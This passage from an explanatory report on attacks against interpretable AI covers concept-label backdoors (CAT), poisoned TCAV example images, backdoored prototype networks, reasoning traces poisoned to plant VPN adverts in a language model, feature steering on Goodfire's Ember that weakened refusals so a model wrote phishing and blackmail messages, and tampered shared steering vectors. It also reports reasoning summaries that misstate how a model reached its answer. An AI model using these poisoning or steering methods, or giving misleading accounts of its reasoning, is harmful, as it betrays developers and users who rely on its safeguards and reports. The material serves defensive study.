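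The stricter rules create more work for developers and sometimes raise their costs. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can significantly increase the amount of text a model generates, which customers pay for. It now offers its own compaction and a way to change tools mid-conversation, so developers don't have to edit earlier messages.

Anthropic tells developers who delete a password or personal data from a conversation to delete every later block of reasoning as well, because any of those blocks might repeat the deleted information and the developer can't check which ones do. If the password appeared near the start of a long task, the model loses nearly all its earlier reasoning, even if only one block mentioned the password.

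### Summaries that users can't check

Users who want to know how a model reached its answer have to rely on the summary, and an authentication tag doesn't show that the summary is accurate. Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning and found many misleading summaries of it, although they don't give a rate. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 was solving a competition geometry problem. The summary describes a step-by-step solution, but in the recovered trace the model recognises the problem and states the correct answer before it calculates anything.

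The researchers also recovered reasoning from GPT-5 in clipped, broken English that is hard to follow. A fluent summary would hide this too, so readers would not know that the trace had become difficult to monitor.

Panfilov and colleagues see a case for hiding some reasoning, since this lets a model think about dangerous material without passing it on. For safety monitoring, though, they would prefer users to see the full text, because a large public could notice problems that a few researchers at the company miss. They suggest that providers consider ending encryption for older models, whose traces would help competitors less than those of the newest models. Users could then check their own transcripts for secrets before sharing them.

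## Concept labels and reasoning steps altered in training data

An attacker who can alter a model's training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger is present. With an ordinary image classifier that identifies species, the attacker might add a small sticker to some training photographs and label them as the same species. The model learns to name that species whenever the sticker appears. It still performs normally on other photographs, so a standard accuracy test doesn't expose the backdoor.

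Training a model with a human-readable stage usually takes extra data, such as a list of concepts for each photograph or written reasoning for each question. An attacker can hide changes in this extra data without altering the photographs, the questions or even the final answers.

### A trigger made of concepts

Suppose a concept bottleneck model trains on five birds. In its training data, 1 means a concept is present and 0 means it is absent. An attacker has changed three entries for the fifth bird.

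| Bird | Red wings | Curved beak | Long tail | Webbed feet | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cardinal |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Curlew |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Magpie |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Duck |
| 5 | 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 | Cardinal → Duck |

The fifth photograph still shows a cardinal. The trigger is the combination of a curved beak and a long tail, which none of the other birds has.

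The model could fit this table by giving "duck" 0.6 points for each of those two concepts. "Curlew" might get 1 point for a curved beak and lose 0.5 for a long tail, and "magpie" the reverse. An ordinary curlew then scores 1 for "curlew" and 0.6 for "duck", so the model names it correctly. Neither concept reveals the backdoor by itself, but if "long tail" is also switched on for the curlew, "duck" rises to 1.2 and "curlew" falls to 0.5, so the model answers "duck".

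### Poisoned birds and animals

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced this attack, called CAT, in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*. A training example (x, c, y) consists of a photograph, its concept labels and its species. CAT changes the example to (x, c′, t), leaving the photograph unchanged. Here c′ is the concept list with the trigger written over some entries, and t is the species the attacker wants.

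They tested CAT on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, with 116 concepts, and on a collection of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 concepts. The trigger covered 20 of the bird concepts and 17 of the animal concepts. The basic version picks the concepts that matter least for recognising the target species, to make the changes less conspicuous. An enhanced version, CAT+, adds concepts one at a time, choosing those most strongly associated with the target. The attack succeeds if the model names the target species when the trigger is present in another species' concept scores.

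| Dataset | Examples altered | Success, CAT | Success, CAT+ | Accuracy without trigger, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2% | 24.4% | 77.7% | 80.3% |
| Birds | 5% | 35.9% | 87.5% | 78.8% |
| Birds | 10% | 59.3% | 93.0% | 75.5% |
| Animals | 2% | 31.4% | 25.3% | 82.9% |
| Animals | 5% | 50.0% | 45.4% | 80.6% |
| Animals | 10% | 64.8% | 65.3% | 77.0% |

Before the attack, accuracy was 80.7% on birds and 84.7% on animals. Altering 2% of the examples therefore lowered accuracy very little, while altering 10% lowered it by 5 to 8 points, which a developer might well notice.

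The bird results in the table are for a single target species, which had the second-highest CAT+ success rate of the 50 that Lai and colleagues tried with 10% of the examples altered. Across those species, CAT+ succeeded between 0.03% and 95% of the time, with a median of about 23%. The median for basic CAT was about 33%, so the large advantage of CAT+ in the table doesn't hold for a typical species.

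Some of CAT+'s success may not come from the backdoor. CAT+ writes 20 values associated with a species into the scores, which could make even an unpoisoned model name that species. The published bird results start at 1% of examples altered, where CAT+ already succeeded 58% of the time. The rise to 93% as more examples were altered shows that poisoning has an effect, but without a test on a clean model, nobody can tell how much of the initial 58% is due to poisoning.

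A developer could also catch this attack by counting the photographs labeled as each species. With 200 species, each accounts for about 0.5% of the training photographs on average. If an attacker relabels 10% of the photographs as one species, that species has about 20 false examples for every genuine one. If the attacker relabels only 2%, the ratio is still about four to one.

Neither version of the attack uses the concepts' names, and neither does the calculation of the smallest edit to a concept score. Legibility still matters, because the columns the attacker changes exist only where people wanted the model to learn concepts they could name. An ordinary image dataset has no such columns.

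### Getting the trigger into a photograph

In their main experiments, Lai and colleagues wrote the trigger directly into the model's concept scores. An attacker who could do that wouldn't need a backdoor, since he could edit the scores to get the answer he wanted. The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker would control only the photograph. He would have to alter its pixels so that the first part of the model computed the 20 trigger values.

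They tried this with a second network that edits photographs. It produced the trigger in 72% of cases, and basic CAT's success rate fell only from 59% to 53%. But the edited photographs didn't resemble the originals closely enough, and the researchers describe the result as a preliminary demonstration. So far, for an attacker who can send photographs but can't edit scores, a trigger in the concepts is much harder to use than an ordinary image backdoor, which only requires adding a sticker.

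It does help the backdoor evade tools that look for triggers in pixels, such as Neural Cleanse. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for a pixel pattern that would make the model assign photographs to that class, and it flags the class if the pattern is unusually small. On a model with a CAT backdoor, it flagged two species that weren't the target and missed the one that was.

### Voting between groups of concepts

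*Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), by many of the same researchers, proposes a defence called ConceptGuard. It groups concepts with similar names, trains a separate classifier on each group, and predicts the species by a vote among the classifiers. If the trigger's concepts end up in different groups, no classifier receives the whole trigger.

ConceptGuard reduced the success rate of CAT from 45% to 12% and that of CAT+ from 90% to 17% with 5% of the examples altered and the bird concepts split into four groups. Accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed. But the results varied erratically with the number of groups. On the animal data, CAT+ succeeded 64% of the time without the defence, 5% with four groups, 68% with five and 9% with six. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't test which number works best against it.

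ConceptGuard also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let N_y be the number of classifiers that vote for the winning species y, and N_l the number that vote for the runner-up l. A trigger with e concepts can reach at most e groups. Each group it reaches can take one vote from y and give one to l, so the lead shrinks by at most 2e. Leaving ties aside, the result can't change as long as

e ≤ (N_y − N_l) / 2

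With four groups, the lead is at most 4, so the guarantee covers triggers of at most two concepts. With six groups, it covers at most three, but the triggers in the experiments had 20 and 17. The guarantee therefore does not explain the large drops in attack success seen in the experiments, and a different attack might succeed more often. The researchers define a measure of how many test photographs the guarantee protects, but report no values for it.

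The guarantee also doesn't cover the effect of false labels. CAT changes the species labels as well as the concepts, so every classifier, including those with untouched concepts, trains on false labels. The proof counts only the groups that contain trigger concepts. It can show that adding the trigger won't change the vote of a model already trained on the false labels, but not that the vote matches what an unaltered dataset would have produced.

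ConceptGuard uses the concepts' names to group them, so legibility might help the defender here. The researchers didn't compare this with random grouping, which might even work better, since an attacker can also read the names and could choose trigger concepts that are likely to end up in the same group.

### The images that define "striped"

Concepts can also enter after a classifier has finished training. A popular method called TCAV tests how much an ordinary image classifier relies on a concept such as "striped". The user collects a few dozen striped images and some random ones, and finds the direction that best separates their activations. TCAV then calculates how quickly the classifier's confidence in "zebra" would rise if the activations for zebra photographs moved along that direction. If a is the list of activations, h(a) the confidence in "zebra" and v the direction for "striped",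 the score for one photograph is

S = ∇h(a) · v

Here ∇h(a) lists how much a small increase in each activation would change the confidence. A large positive average suggests that the classifier relies on stripes.

The example images alone define "striped", which makes them an attractive target. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, altered sets of 40 striped images by changing each pixel by at most about 3% of its range. They chose changes that moved the images' activations towards the average for a collection of unrelated images. They did not change the classifier, which recognised zebras as before.

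Across four layers of the classifier, the score for stripes fell from 0.66–0.90 with the original images to 0.17–0.44 with the altered ones. A user who relied on the lower scores would conclude that stripes matter much less to the classifier than they do.

Brown and Kvinge also added random noise to the images as a baseline. At three of the layers, noise lowered the score by only 0.01 to 0.08. At the fourth, it lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.62, more than half as much as the typical attack did, so the method is fragile at that layer even without an attack.

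The attack can also make an irrelevant concept seem important. After the researchers moved the activations for pictures of corgis towards those for honeycomb textures, TCAV results indicated that corgis mattered for recognising honeycombs. Someone could use this to discredit a good classifier by making it appear to rely on irrelevant concepts. The opposite attack could hide a real dependence from an auditor.

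The attacker must be able to edit the example images but doesn't need a copy of the exact classifier. Images altered for one network also misled TCAV on two others with different designs, except at one layer. People reuse sets of example images, as they do the text collections used to build steering vectors, so a single altered set could spoil many audits.

Brown and Kvinge tried to expose the change by generating pictures of what the altered direction represented. The pictures had odd colours but still looked striped, so a user who checked them would probably have accepted the label.

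### Whether labels help an inspector

Prototype networks, which display stored image patches as their evidence, are also meant to be easy to check. Baniecki and Biecek made them display cars as evidence for birds. This was possible because the networks measure similarity by their activations, which may not match what people see. For each stored patch, the researchers searched a collection of car photographs for the part with the most similar activations. In one network, black wings matched the doors of black cars. They then retrained the network's last layer to compensate for the difference. Accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.7% in the best of three networks, and from 84.5% to 77.8% in the smallest.

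They also planted backdoors in another type of prototype network, which classifies skin lesions and x-rays. They trained the network to change its diagnosis when a trigger, a small patch, appeared in a corner of the image, but to keep displaying nearly the same evidence. In the most successful version for skin lesions, the trigger changed 91% of diagnoses, and accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.1 points of the original. When they let the displayed evidence change too, the success rate rose to 97%, and the network could show persuasive evidence for the false diagnosis.

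Baniecki and Biecek argue that concept bottleneck models would make such tampering easier to notice. A stored patch has no agreed meaning, so users may persuade themselves that they see a resemblance. A score for "red wings" has a definite meaning, and anyone can check it against the bird in the photograph. If the model relies on an irrelevant shortcut, the shortcut will at least have a name. The argument is good, but they didn't test it. They also wrote that nobody had yet studied backdoors in concept bottleneck models, although CAT had appeared the year before.

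In a small test in the CAT study, Lai and colleagues gave three computer vision experts 60 lists of bird concepts, half of which contained the trigger, and asked which lists had been tampered with. Their accuracy was 52%, 48% and 48%, no better than guessing. The expert with the best score on the study's main measure had flagged 59 of the 60 lists.

However, the experts were instructed not to rely on the photographs or species labels, so they could not make the comparison that Baniecki and Biecek have in mind. Nobody can tell whether "red wings" is false without seeing the bird. GPT-4 with vision did receive the photographs and labels and was right only 43 to 48% of the time, but it too flagged nearly everything, and it is now an old model.

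Label quality also matters. One expert complained that many of the ordinary labels were wrong, which made the false ones hard to pick out. In Koh and colleagues' version of the data, all birds of a species share the same concepts, so a relabelled cardinal would stand out among the ducks. Lai and colleagues kept the differences between individual birds, which also kept the annotators' mistakes.

A fairer test would show inspectors the photographs with either concept scores or matching patches, and compare how often they noticed tampering. I expect concept scores to work better for a handful of birds, but with thousands of birds and 116 concepts for each, few people would check closely enough to benefit.

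### Advertisements in chemistry reasoning

Training data for language models often includes written reasoning, and developers download much of it from public collections. In *Thought-Transfer*, a paper named after its attack, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning in 1% of the examples in such a collection but kept every question and final answer.

In one experiment, the researchers inserted recommendations for a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's internet traffic, into the reasoning for ten organic chemistry problems from a set of 1,000 examples. A language model blended the two subjects, for example by comparing the protection of a chemical reaction with the protection of research data, and then returned to the problem. The attack left the correct answers and the steps that led to them in place, so a developer who checked the answers would find nothing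 wrong.

The researchers trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B on the altered collection and asked it 100 new questions on the target subject.

| Hidden content | Subject of the altered examples | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Advert for an invented chemistry textbook | Chemistry | 79% |
| False definition of a chemical concept | Chemistry | 43% |
| Advert for a VPN | Chemistry | 69% |
| Exaggerated claims about VPN privacy | Chemistry | 22% |
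| Unverified software package in web-scraping code | Various programming tasks | 98% |

Before training, the model did none of these things. In the two experiments with chemistry content, the researchers also asked the model about unrelated subjects, and its answers never included the hidden content. False beliefs were harder to plant than adverts, probably because they conflicted with what the model had already learned.

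A model trained on chemistry questions later advertised a VPN to people who asked about privacy. Chaudhari and colleagues describe this as transfer between unrelated tasks, but the altered reasoning in the training data discussed privacy and named the product, so the subject was not new to the model, although the questions were. The model's answers to users repeated material that had appeared in the training data's reasoning but not in its final answers. This is still worrying, because developers may pay less attention to reasoning than to answers.

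In the VPN advert experiment, training on the altered collection also raised the model's scores on three tests of mathematics and science by about 10 to 13 percentage points, compared with its scores before any reasoning training. This gives developers a reason to adopt the collection. The alterations didn't cause the improvement, since scores stayed about the same whatever share of the examples the researchers altered.

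The effect was hard to remove. Further training on clean examples lowered the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%. Training a smaller model to prefer correct mathematical reasoning lowered the success rate from 60% to 51%, but also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 64% to 51%.

Automatic checks on the data did little better. One filter flagged text to which a language model assigns low probability, a common sign of tampering. When set to catch 15% of the altered reasoning, it also rejected 18% of the clean reasoning, so it was worse than picking examples at random. The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how consistent each trace was. When the hidden content was also about chemistry, a threshold that rejected 14% of clean traces caught 18% of the blended ones. In a collection of 1,000 examples with ten altered, a developer would throw away about 139 good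 examples to remove about two bad ones. The check worked better on blended traces whose hidden content was unrelated to chemistry, and on a cruder version of the attack that added the foreign reasoning at the end, where it caught 41%.

It is unclear whether reasoning is a better place for an attacker to hide such material than the final answer. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, most earlier attacks with high success rates changed the question, the reasoning and the answer together, so a developer could catch them by checking the answers. An earlier attempt that kept the responses clean succeeded only 5 to 15% of the time. However, those attacks had different goals, and Chaudhari and colleagues report no experiment with the same adverts in the answers alone. Adverts placed there might work just as well, in which case the main advantage of altering the reasoning would be that fewer people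 check it.

The researchers didn't test human readers either. Someone who read all 1,000 traces would probably wonder why several chemistry problems recommended a VPN, but might not question a reference to a chemistry textbook. A person could realistically read a collection of that size, but one of the most popular public collections has 228,000 examples, and a single trace can run to thousands of words.

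## A public service for turning model features up and down

In late 2024 the company Goodfire launched Ember, an online service that let developers turn named features inside two of Meta's open Llama models up or down. Goodfire ran the models and gave customers direct write access to the activations.

Bissell (2025) demonstrated the service to an audience of engineers in *Why you should care about AI interpretability*. He gave a Llama model his email address and told it never to reveal the address. The model agreed, then revealed it as soon as he asked. Bissell clicked on the word "confidential", and Ember listed the features behind it, including one for sensitive and protected information. He raised that feature by about 60%, and the model declined to give out the address. A single success is little evidence of reliability, but it shows how feature names help an honest user find the right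 control by reading a short list.

Ember could also choose features automatically from a short description of the behaviour a customer wanted. An independent test, *Mind the Coherence Gap*, compared this mode with ordinary written instructions on ten goals and two models. The instructions worked better overall, and the automatic steering made answers less coherent.

### From activations to named features

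Ember found its features with sparse autoencoders. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains the method, which the company first used on an earlier Llama model. Let x be the list of activations at one token. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list h, with one entry per feature, and then tries to rebuild x from h:

h = max(0, W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d h + b_d

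Here W_e and W_d are tables of weights, and b_e and b_d are lists of constants. Training adjusts all four to make this total small:

‖x − x̂‖² + β Σ_i |h_i|

The first term penalises a poor copy of x. The second penalises active features, so the network learns to use only a few at a time. β sets the balance between the two terms. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, the version for the 8B model had about 91 active features at a typical token. Each column of W_d is one direction in the model's activation space. Since a few of these directions have to reconstruct x, researchers hope each will match a single idea.

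Training produces feature directions without labels, so Goodfire collected pieces of text that activated each feature, some strongly and some weakly, and asked Claude what they had in common. Goodfire then checked whether a model could use the resulting label to tell text that activated the feature from text that didn't.

A label made this way describes the text in which a feature is normally active, so it is only indirect evidence of what turning the feature up will do when the model is discussing something else. Goodfire also found that its labels were often poor for the most influential features, many of which are active on punctuation or special tokens.

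### The steering formula

The autoencoder's copy of x is imperfect, so x = x̂ + ε, where ε is the error. Suppose a customer raises feature i by an amount s. The copy changes by s times d_i, the column of W_d that belongs to that feature. Goodfire's method leaves the error alone and passes the result to the model's next layer:

x′ = x + s d_i

So turning a feature up means adding a fixed direction, scaled by the chosen strength. Researchers usually write the general formula as

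x′ = x + αv

where v is any direction of length 1 and α is the strength. The formula is the same for a labelled feature, a random direction or the difference between two sets of texts. The label plays no part in the calculation.

A feature can do what its name suggests and still have other effects. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, Goodfire asked a model about the Andromeda galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.5, the model switched fully to pirate speech. At 0.6 it got the galaxy's size wrong, at 1 it got many facts wrong, and at 1.4 every factual claim was false. Goodfire didn't know why. The language model that scored the answers still gave the one at 1.4 a high mark, because it scored only coherence and style.

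### Filters and removed features

McGrath describes three precautions in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*. Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous, explicit or malicious content, filtered user inputs and model outputs, and gave safety researchers access to the removed features only on request.

Goodfire removed about 30% of the features for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model. These figures include dead features, which never became active. Goodfire didn't say how many of the removed features were dead, so it's unclear how many were harmful or whether the smaller model had more harmful ones. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which the autoencoders had learned from a collection of people's conversations with chatbots.

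These precautions applied only to the hosted service. In January 2025 Goodfire published the autoencoders for download, and Meta had already published the Llama weights. Neuronpedia, a public site for studying features, also lets users steer the 70B model with features from layer 50, the layer that Goodfire used. Goodfire argued that publishing the autoencoders would add little to the most serious risks, such as biological weapons, because the Llama models weren't capable enough.

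In notices on its website dated February 2026, Goodfire said it had deprecated the demonstration interface and the API, but gave no reason. That month it also described a different product, a platform for designing and monitoring models that it uses with its customers, so the reason may have been commercial. No published source connects the deprecation to the safety problem that Korznikov and colleagues had already found.

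### Harmless names and random directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested steered models on 100 harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, named features and random directions both raised compliance to an average of 4.6%. The researchers steered Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, but tested named features only on Llama 3.1 8B, using an autoencoder from Goodfire.

To make pushes comparable across layers, Korznikov and colleagues set the strength to α = cμ, where μ is the average length of the activations in the layer and c is a multiplier. In the main test on Llama, c was 0.75. That is a large push, but at the middle layer it reduced the model's accuracy on a standard knowledge test by less than 1%, so a user might not notice anything wrong until someone asked for something dangerous.

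Compliance varied widely between requests. Random directions got Llama to comply with 13% of requests about fraud and deception, but with only about 0.1% of those for sexual content or economic harm. Of 1,000 named features, 817 made the model comply with at least one request, 353 with at least five, and the most damaging one with 35. Random directions were about as likely to be dangerous, and 387 out of 1,000 made the model comply with at least five requests.

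The most damaging features have innocuous-sounding names, such as "brand identity", "providing a list of options" and one for verbs like "might" and "could". A reviewer looking for dangerous features would have no reason to remove any of these, and a company writing marketing copy might well want to turn up "brand identity".

Korznikov and colleagues then tried that feature on Ember with its default settings. They print five answers in which the model complied with requests such as writing a phishing email or a blackmail message. It often began with a disclaimer or called the request fictional, then supplied what the user had asked for. The researchers chose a feature that had already worked well, and they report no success rate, so the test doesn't measure how often Ember failed. But the feature had passed Goodfire's moderation, and the service's filters evidently didn't stop those answers.

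### How the figures changed

An earlier version of the study reported that random steering raised compliance to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model, and that steering with named features raised it by a further 2 to 4 percentage points. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Korznikov and colleagues give a range of 1% to 13% for random steering and say that named features have "comparable" potential.

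The revised paper doesn't explain the revision, though different steering strengths could account for part of it. Random directions still succeed 18% of the time on a single request to the 8B Llama model at the highest strength, and about 25% of the time on the 70B model in a test with tuned strengths. One caption also gives the number of features that worked on at least five requests as 668 instead of 353, probably left over from the earlier version.

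The change in wording about named features matters more here than the percentages. The earlier figures suggested that readable features carried a modest extra risk. The only remaining evidence for this is the gap of 1 to 4 points in the small test on one request, so the features may still have a small extra effect.

### Why banning features isn't enough

Steering the model in a random direction, which matches no named feature, weakens refusals similarly to steering with named features. Goodfire therefore could not have fixed the problem by removing certain features. Customers who can push the activations hard enough will sometimes weaken refusals, whichever feature they adjust.

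A provider could catch many of the most dangerous features by testing them on a broad set of harmful requests instead of reading their names. Korznikov and colleagues consider testing impractical, since a feature that worked on one category of harmful request was often little better than average on another. That is too pessimistic about the worst features, which are much more dangerous than the rest. If every feature had the same independent 4.6% chance of working on each request, more than 99% of them would work on at least one of 100 requests, and it would be almost impossible for any to work on 35. In fact, 18% worked on none. Testing would still miss features that work only on requests outside the set.

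Combinations of features are harder to screen. An autoencoder usually has far more features than the layer has dimensions, so even after Goodfire removed 30% of them, a customer able to set many features at once could probably have produced almost any direction, including ones that nobody had reviewed. Combining directions can also make steering much more harmful. Korznikov and colleagues merged random directions that had each made a model comply with one harmful request, and the result raised compliance with other harmful requests about fourfold on average. On Falcon3-7B compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4%, though on one of the Qwen models the merged direction did worse than ordinary random steering. The method required steering the model and seeing its answers, but not having its weights.

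A provider can limit how many features a customer changes at once and how strongly. It can also check the model's answers, which works the same way whatever direction the customer used, although Ember's filters show that such checks can fail. Other researchers are exploring ways to train models to detect changes to their own activations.

An attacker who has a model's weights doesn't need features or any other interpretability tool, because he can fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of his choice). *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) recounts a finding by Qi and colleagues (2023) that a small number of malicious examples could undo a model's safety training, and that even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakened it. With open models like Llama, the new risk from feature steering therefore falls mainly on people who steer a model for an innocent purpose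 and don't check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

### Steering by honest developers

Xiong and colleagues studied that situation in experiments where the developer chooses the steering vector and the attacker can only send messages. The vector is untampered, unlike the poisoned ones in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*.

They built two vectors for each of three open models. One was meant to make the model more willing to help, and was built from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusal and a helpful reply. The other was meant to make the model answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Both worked. On Gemma-7B, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of valid JSON answers rose from 69% to 81%.

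The researchers then sent the models 400 harmful requests, both directly and with automated jailbreak methods, which repeatedly reword a request until the model complies. Steering made the models more vulnerable, raising the jailbreaks' success rate above 80%, and in some cases to nearly 99%. The first vector's effect is easy to understand because it was meant to reduce refusals and nothing confined it to harmless requests. The JSON vector is more worrying because output format has no obvious connection with safety.

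Xiong and colleagues suggest that both vectors change the first few words of the answer. Refusals usually begin with a phrase like "I cannot", and a model that starts with something else tends to continue without refusing. A vector that favours a helpful opening, or the opening bracket of a JSON file, makes a refusal phrase less likely. Xiong and colleagues found that the steered and unsteered models' predictions differed most at the first few tokens, which fits this account. Yamaguchi and colleagues had similarly found that, for some requests, the first sentence of the reasoning trace nearly determined whether the model complied.

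### Overlap with the refusal direction

A different explanation draws on Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found a single "refusal direction" in models' activations that strongly controls refusal. Removing it made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If a vector for some other purpose happens to point partly against this direction, adding that vector will weaken refusals as a side effect.

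The usual measure of overlap between a vector v and the refusal direction r is their cosine similarity:

cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (‖v‖ ‖r‖)

It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six open models towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They built each steering vector by contrasting the activations for answers that showed the trait with the activations for answers that showed its opposite. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Here too, a trait's name was an unreliable guide to how steering would affect safety. For instance, steering a model towards coordinating with other AIs made it harder to jailbreak.

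Overlap with the refusal direction predicted the effects much better. In five of the six models, vectors that pointed against the refusal direction raised the success rate and vectors that pointed along it lowered it, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no such pattern. Each correlation rests on only about nine vectors, judging by the published statistics, and all five come from the jailbreak that gave the clearest results. Removing the part of a vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced its effect on safety, which is better evidence of a causal link.

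Korznikov and colleagues reject overlap with the refusal direction as an explanation for their results. The 30 most damaging features had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with that direction, and the seven worst ranged from −0.022 to 0.024. Chance alone would produce values almost as large. The squares of a random direction's cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. The 8B Llama model has 4,096 dimensions in each layer, so a typical cosine is 1/√4096, or about 0.016.

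Even the most damaging feature worked on only 35 of 100 requests, which also suggests that steering does not simply suppress refusal. If it did, it should work on most requests, as removing the refusal direction does. Korznikov and colleagues think that steering disrupts the calculations that lead the model to refuse, particularly in its early and middle layers.

Both groups may be right, because their main results concern different kinds of vector. A vector made by contrasting sycophantic answers with frank ones can easily push the model strongly towards agreeing with the user, which works against refusal. Such vectors vary widely in how much they overlap with the refusal direction, and this overlap explains most of the variation in harm. Random directions and most autoencoder features have almost no overlap with it, so any damage they do must have another cause. That damage is also smaller,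 averaging 4.6% of plain requests on Llama 3.1 8B. Korznikov and colleagues also steered the same model with vectors made by contrast, and compliance varied by language, from 0.9% for Arabic to 12.4% for Russian. Measuring how much these vectors overlap with the refusal direction would help show how much each cause contributes.

### Separating the effect from the damage

If overlap were the whole explanation, removing the refusal direction from a steering vector would make it safe. Li and Kasneci, who both worked on the overlap study, tested this more thoroughly a few months later in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026). They used three models, three traits and seven kinds of attack, including plain harmful requests. The table gives average attack success rates.

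| Model | No steering | Ordinary steering | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid 45% of the added risk on the larger Qwen model, but only about 13–15% on the other two. So even for the kind of vector that the overlap theory describes best, this direction accounts for less than half of the added risk. Li and Kasneci cite other research that found several independent refusal directions in the same model.

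Their own method, called CAST, learns which direction to remove. Training looks for a unit vector r̂ that leaves the steered model at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as the unsteered one. It must also keep the intended effect and avoid new refusals of harmless requests. The corrected vector is

v* = v − (r̂ · v) r̂

and the method then stretches v* back to the original length. On average it kept between 88% and 113% of the intended change in behaviour, depending on the model. It also worked against three kinds of attack that training hadn't included. The main cost was a few more refusals of borderline but harmless requests, at most about 4 percentage points more than with ordinary steering.

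Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is separate from the useful part. The formula allows another interpretation, because removing a direction can also add something new. For example, if v = (1, 0) and the learned direction is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 0.6, so v* = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). Rescaling v* to the original length gives (0.8, −0.6), so the second entry has changed from 0 to −0.6. In general, the method can turn v into any vector of the same length that lies less than 90 degrees from it.

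That may be why attacks on the two Qwen models succeeded less often with the corrected vectors than with no steering at all. If training had only removed a harmful part, the success rate should have returned to roughly its level without steering. The results show that a similar vector can provide the same benefit with little or no loss of safety, which is what a developer needs. They are weaker evidence that the original vector contained a distinct harmful part.

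The correction took about 90 minutes per vector on one high-end chip for the smaller models. That is reasonable for a company that steers its chatbot with one vector. For a service like Ember, correcting 1,000 features would take about 1,500 hours, and Li and Kasneci didn't test whether corrected vectors stay safe when a customer combines them. An attacker who can choose their own vector also has no reason to use a corrected one.

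## Steering files shared between users

People who steer a model often download a steering vector or a set of texts for computing one. Whoever made the shared file can indirectly change the activations of every model steered with it, without needing to access those models or send them a message.

### From pairs of texts to a vector

The most common method starts with pairs of texts that differ in one respect. For a vector that produces bullet points, each pair might contain a request with the instruction "use bullet points" and the same request without it. The user runs every text through the model and records the activations at one layer. The vector is the average for the texts with the instruction minus the average for the texts without it:

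v = (1/N) Σ h(x_i⁺) − (1/N) Σ h(x_i⁻)

Here N is the number of pairs, x_i⁺ and x_i⁻ are the two texts in pair i, and h(x) is the list of activations for text x. The subtraction cancels most of what the two texts share, such as their topic.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and the second rose when the model was about to use bullet points.

| Pair | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
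| 1 | (0.2, 1.0) | (0.3, 0.2) |
| 2 | (0.4, 1.2) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Average | (0.3, 1.1) | (0.3, 0.3) |

The difference between the averages is (0, 0.8). Adding it to the model's activations raises the second and leaves the first alone.

In *Representation Engineering*, Willison called such vectors surprisingly easy to create and apply. The tutorial he recommended uses contrasts such as "Act extremely happy" and "Act extremely sad", and calculates the vector slightly differently, by finding the main direction in which the activations vary. The user still has to write good pairs and find a layer and a strength that work, but downloading a vector avoids this work. According to *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, people already share vectors for models such as Llama 3 and Mistral Large on Hugging Face. llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, applies a downloaded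 vector through a single setting. Sharing vectors is still rare compared with sharing whole models.

A steering vector only fits the model it came from, because each model learns its own directions. But anyone can use text pairs to compute a new vector for a different model.

Some steering vectors are security measures, so careful users have reason to want them too. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) found a direction linked to obeying instructions hidden in documents and subtracted it whenever a model read a tool's output. Across five open models, this reduced the success rate of attacks using hidden instructions from 21–100% to 0–17% without retraining.

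### Altered texts, same advertised effect

*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, by Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, studies an attack by a contributor who publishes text pairs, the steering vector computed from them and a recommended strength. The contributor has changed a few words in the texts so that the vector also weakens the model's refusals. A cautious user reads the texts, recomputes the vector and tries it on some harmless requests, then starts using it if everything looks right.

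The researchers tested vectors for answering in Spanish, in French, in lower case and in bold type on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 20 pairs of texts for each of the eight combinations of behaviour and model. They altered 4–6% of the tokens, mostly by swapping words for near-synonyms, and did not change the instruction that defined the behaviour.

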